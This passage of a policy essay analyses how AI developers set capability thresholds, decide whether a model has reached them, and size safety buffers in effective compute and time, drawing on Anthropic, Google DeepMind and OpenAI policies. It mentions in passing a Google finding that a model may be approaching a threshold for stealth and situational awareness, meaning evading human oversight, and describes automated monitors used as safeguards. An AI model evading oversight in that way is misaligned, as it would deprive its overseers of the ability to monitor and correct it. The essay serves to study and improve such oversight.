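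However, a developer can almost never rule out a small chance of meaningful help. As models improve on knowledge tests, every new one may get the same rating, which would then be useless for identifying the more dangerous models. Biologists would have legitimate requests refused, and developers would have less reason to pay for difficult trials if the results didn't affect their safeguards. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask the more basic question of whether the tests behind such decisions measure the danger at all.

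Hong and colleagues' figures could lead a developer to add safeguards or not, depending on its decision rule. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of an attacker's chance of success, and their results applied to a real attack. A developer that waited for proof of a doubling would not add safeguards, because the best estimate is only 1.4, but one that acted unless it could rule out a doubling would add them. Anterola and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to act if the 90th percentile of the estimate exceeds two. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, that percentile is about 2.1 for a typical task but about 1.9 for the whole core sequence, so even under the compromise the decision would depend on which estimate the developer used.

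In biology, the case for precaution is stronger than the case against it as long as the safeguards stay narrow, because a mistaken restriction is easier to undo than a mistaken release. In cyber, developers can reasonably expect more positive evidence of dangerous capability, since testers can watch a model complete most of an attack. OpenAI made a positive finding when it judged that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical cyber level, which is a stronger claim than saying it could not rule that level out.

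### Google's decision on Argon

Google's finding that it could not rule out Argon approaching two CCLs was more tentative. Google did not claim that Argon had reached either level, and was unsure whether it was even approaching them. The company reported a "significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models in the areas its safety policy covers. It also could not rule out that Argon was approaching a TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's potential to evade human oversight.

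Google nevertheless responded as though the danger might be real. thezvi describes safeguards that include automated filters and monitors that run while the model is in use, followed by action against the accounts of people who misuse it. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models, The Indian Express reported. It planned to admit a group of cyber defenders first, then paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, and then a wider public.

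The main objection is that Google chose the tests, decided what the results meant and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. thezvi complains that the report often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean. He also says the industry is moving towards "holistic" assessment, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall view. He thinks this works at a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely at one that only wants to look safe. He considers the three leading companies' decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them will make firm commitments.

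Google's report has sections on independent external testing for both CBRN and cyber risks, which makes it harder to dismiss the findings as purely internal. But external testers can supply evidence without having any power over the decision, and Google still decided how much weight to give their results.

In this case, Google's judgment delayed the wider release of a new model, which went against its commercial interest, so there is little sign that it assessed its own model too leniently. The objection is more serious when a company says it *can* rule out that its model has reached a threshold, because outsiders then have to trust that its testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

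## How early a developer must act: safety buffers in computation and time

Suppose a developer tests its models in January and again in July. A model could pass a capability threshold in March, and the developer would then keep or sell it until July without the promised safeguards. Constant testing would close the gap, but thorough tests are slow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) allowed about a month for a full round of tests. Developers therefore try to design tests that give warning while a model is still some way below the threshold.

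### Building in a margin

Shah and colleagues call this margin a safety buffer. Developers measure it in months or in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles its computation and makes its training methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Nobody can measure effective compute directly. Anthropic planned to estimate it from a model's performance, by working out how much more computation an older model would have needed to match that performance. It called the method an open research question.

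The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a margin that covers the gap between tests and the time it needs to prepare safeguards.
2. It estimates the score of a model that far below the threshold. That score becomes the alarm.
3. It tests often enough that no model can cross the whole margin between two tests.
4. When a model reaches the alarm score, the developer prepares the safeguards and keeps the model below the threshold until they are ready.

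The second step is the hardest, because it requires a forecast about models that don't exist yet. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model at the threshold would score 80 per cent and that each fourfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points. For a fourfold margin, the developer would set the alarm at 65 per cent. Shah and colleagues cite work by Owen in which forecasts of broad benchmark scores were off by up to 20 points across a tenfold increase in compute. An error that large would exceed the 15-point gap between the alarm and the threshold. A forecast across a fourfold increase should be more accurate, but dangerous abilities are narrower than what broad benchmarks measure, and scores on single tasks are harder to predict.

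### Fixed intervals, and why companies dropped them

Anthropic (2023) put numbers on these steps in the first version of its safety policy. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer. If a model reached the warning threshold before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training.

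Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was similar. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If the tests gave an early warning before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to keep models from reaching the threshold without those safeguards.

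Both companies have since changed or dropped some of these figures. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its intervals with a promise to test its most powerful models "regularly".

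The current policies tie testing and reporting more closely to releases. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a public risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. Its timing rules no longer mention effective compute.

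Waiting for a release makes sense for safeguards such as filters on a model's answers, since the public can't misuse a model it can't reach, and the developer can always delay the launch. Waiting makes less sense for security, because a thief can steal a model's weights before release. That is a good reason to test during training, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023. Google still assesses models during development "as appropriate", which leaves the timing to the company. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but this rule does not cover help with biological weapons.

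### How long a buffer lasts

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a fourfold buffer lasts log 4 / log g years. For example, if computation grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, g is 15 and the buffer lasts about six months.

Published estimates fall on both sides of this. Shah and colleagues cite fourfold annual growth in the computation used for the largest training runs and algorithmic progress that doubles effective compute every eight months, which together give about 11-fold growth a year. Anthropic used similar figures in 2024 but added an informally estimated threefold annual gain from improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools. This brought its total to about 35-fold.

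Anthropic also considered what would happen if AI began to speed up AI research. It set the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, or about 1,000-fold growth in a year.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Fourfold buffer lasts | Sixfold buffer lasts | 1.5-fold buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-fold | 7 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| 35-fold | 5 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |
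| 1,000-fold | 2.4 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |

The last column shows the worst case under Anthropic's 2023 rules. A model could score just below the alarm, a little more than sixfold short of the threshold, and Anthropic might not test again until effective compute had grown fourfold, leaving only a 1.5-fold margin. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about half a year, but a 1.5-fold margin lasts about six weeks. A month of testing would then leave around eleven days to prepare safeguards, which could be far too little time.

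These are trends for the whole industry, and a single developer's progress is much less even. A developer may train nothing larger for months and then start a run that passes several test points. In a 90-day run that uses computation at a steady rate, the last fourfold increase in total computation takes about 67 days and the last 1.5-fold increase takes 30. The developer can, however, stop the run.

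### An alarm the developer can move

Google DeepMind now uses adjustable alert thresholds, which are test results or expert findings indicating that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small, the company may test more often or change the threshold.

Cyber capabilities show why a developer might need this freedom. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. An alarm set to give six months' warning at the first rate would give only about three and a half months at the second. Google could respond by setting the alarm to trigger at a lower level of capability, but a developer with a fixed rule would have to amend its policy to do the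 same.

But Google can also raise the alert threshold. As of April 2026, if a model reaches the threshold but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response may include updating the threshold. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had instead proposed adding further assessments when a model reached the threshold while still quite distant from the critical level.

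It makes sense to allow this because a test that every new model passes no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and a company that responds to constant false alarms will waste effort or start ignoring them. But the company judges whether an alarm is false when it already has a model it may want to release, and the people who would lose from a delay can decide that the alarm was wrong.

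Anthropic handled the same problem better in 2023. It too could replace a test that proved overly cautious, but only after it paused training, confirmed that the model was not close to the danger level and revised its public policy with its board's approval. The passage that lets Google update an alert threshold also requires the model to be far from the critical level, but it does not mention a pause, a public revision or board approval.

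A developer could keep most of the benefits of flexibility if it were free to lower an alarm threshold at any time but had to publish an explanation before raising one. It could also set a maximum number of months between tests, since outsiders can check a date much more easily than a company's estimate of its own effective compute. Anthropic's schedule for risk reports comes close to this, although a deadline for publishing a report doesn't fix when the tests take place.

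### Whether ability grows smoothly enough

Fixed and adjustable buffers both fail if a model can go from harmless to dangerous between tests. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is approximately continuous, but their approach can tolerate some jumps if they are not too large, too frequent or spread across many abilities at once. Less predictable progress requires a wider buffer, which at some point becomes too burdensome to maintain.

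Shah and colleagues present fairly strong evidence that general ability improves smoothly. In one study they cite, Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation. Progress on individual tasks is less smooth, but Shah and colleagues still found only a few cases in which models jumped from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct. One involved mathematical word problems and another a test that its designers had chosen to trip up language models. Both jumps came with roughly a tenfold increase in training computation or more, so a developer testing at every fourfold increase would have had at least one chance to examine a model in between.

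Some apparent leaps come from how researchers score a test. If a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only for completing all of them, its score can stay at zero while it masters one step after another. Partial credit would show the improvement. But Shah and colleagues admit that researchers may find the smoother measure only after the leap has happened, and that the ability to do the whole task is often what matters in the end.

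A capability threshold usually concerns a narrow ability, where the evidence for continuity is weaker. Shah and colleagues argue that a sudden gain in one ability is less dangerous than it looks, because a real attack needs many abilities and the others will still limit the attacker. This argument is convincing if the model has to carry out the whole attack, but less so if a human attacker needs it only for the one step they can't do themselves, as in many uplift scenarios.

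A model's abilities can also improve after release if someone finds a better way to prompt it or connect it to tools. Shah and colleagues consider this potentially destabilising when the method works through ordinary access to the model, because many users would gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety. A buffer based only on training computation would not account for these gains.

For this reason Anthropic treated six months of accumulated improvements as grounds for a new assessment, whether or not it had trained a larger model. At its informal estimate of threefold gains a year, six months would use up a factor of about 1.7 of the buffer. That is manageable if the gains arrive steadily, but a single discovery could bring a year's worth in a week. The developer of a hosted model could then add filters or restrict access, but a developer cannot take back published weights, so it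 needs a much wider margin before releasing them.

### Whether safeguards can be ready in time

There is little evidence on how long safeguards take to prepare, but some clearly take longer than the buffers in the table last. In September 2023 Anthropic said it was already preparing its Level 3 protections. It first released a model under them in 2025, at least fifteen months later. This probably overstates the time needed, since for much of that period Anthropic had no model that required the protections. Still, fifteen months is more than twice as long as a fourfold buffer lasts, even at the slower growth rate. A developer can also reach the next threshold quickly. OpenAI's models went from its High cyber level to Critical in about seven months.

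Some safeguards are much faster to put in place. Anthropic listed several stopgaps in 2024, including blocking a model's responses, switching to a weaker model for risky subjects, and making automated monitors more sensitive. A buffer of a few months may well be enough for these, especially if the developer has already built the filters for an earlier model. Anthropic now plans to maintain its Level 3 protections permanently, so it no longer has to build safeguards against the dangers they cover from scratch each time a model approaches the threshold.

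Security against the most capable thieves takes longer to build. In 2024 Anthropic expected that even Level 3 security would need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees working on security and related tasks. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, it now recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND. For its own models at that threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as Level 3, applied to more uses. It also plans "moonshot" research into protecting models from the best-resourced attackers, but a developer can't count on a research breakthrough arriving within a six-month buffer.

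A short buffer would matter less if developers reliably stopped when safeguards were late. Anthropic promised this in its first policy, but now says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because less careful competitors might move ahead. It says it would strongly consider a pause in some cases. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 only that its response "may" involve pausing deployment or development.

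A developer that won't promise to stop has to start its slowest safeguards well before any test gives warning. A buffer long enough for fifteen months of preparation would have to be about 20-fold at the slower growth rate and 85-fold at the faster one, and forecasts of test scores are unlikely to be reliable over such large increases. Shah and colleagues suggest preparing safeguards according to forecasts of when models will reach a threshold. For security, this means accepting that work may start earlier than necessary, because a developer that waits for a test result will probably finish too late.
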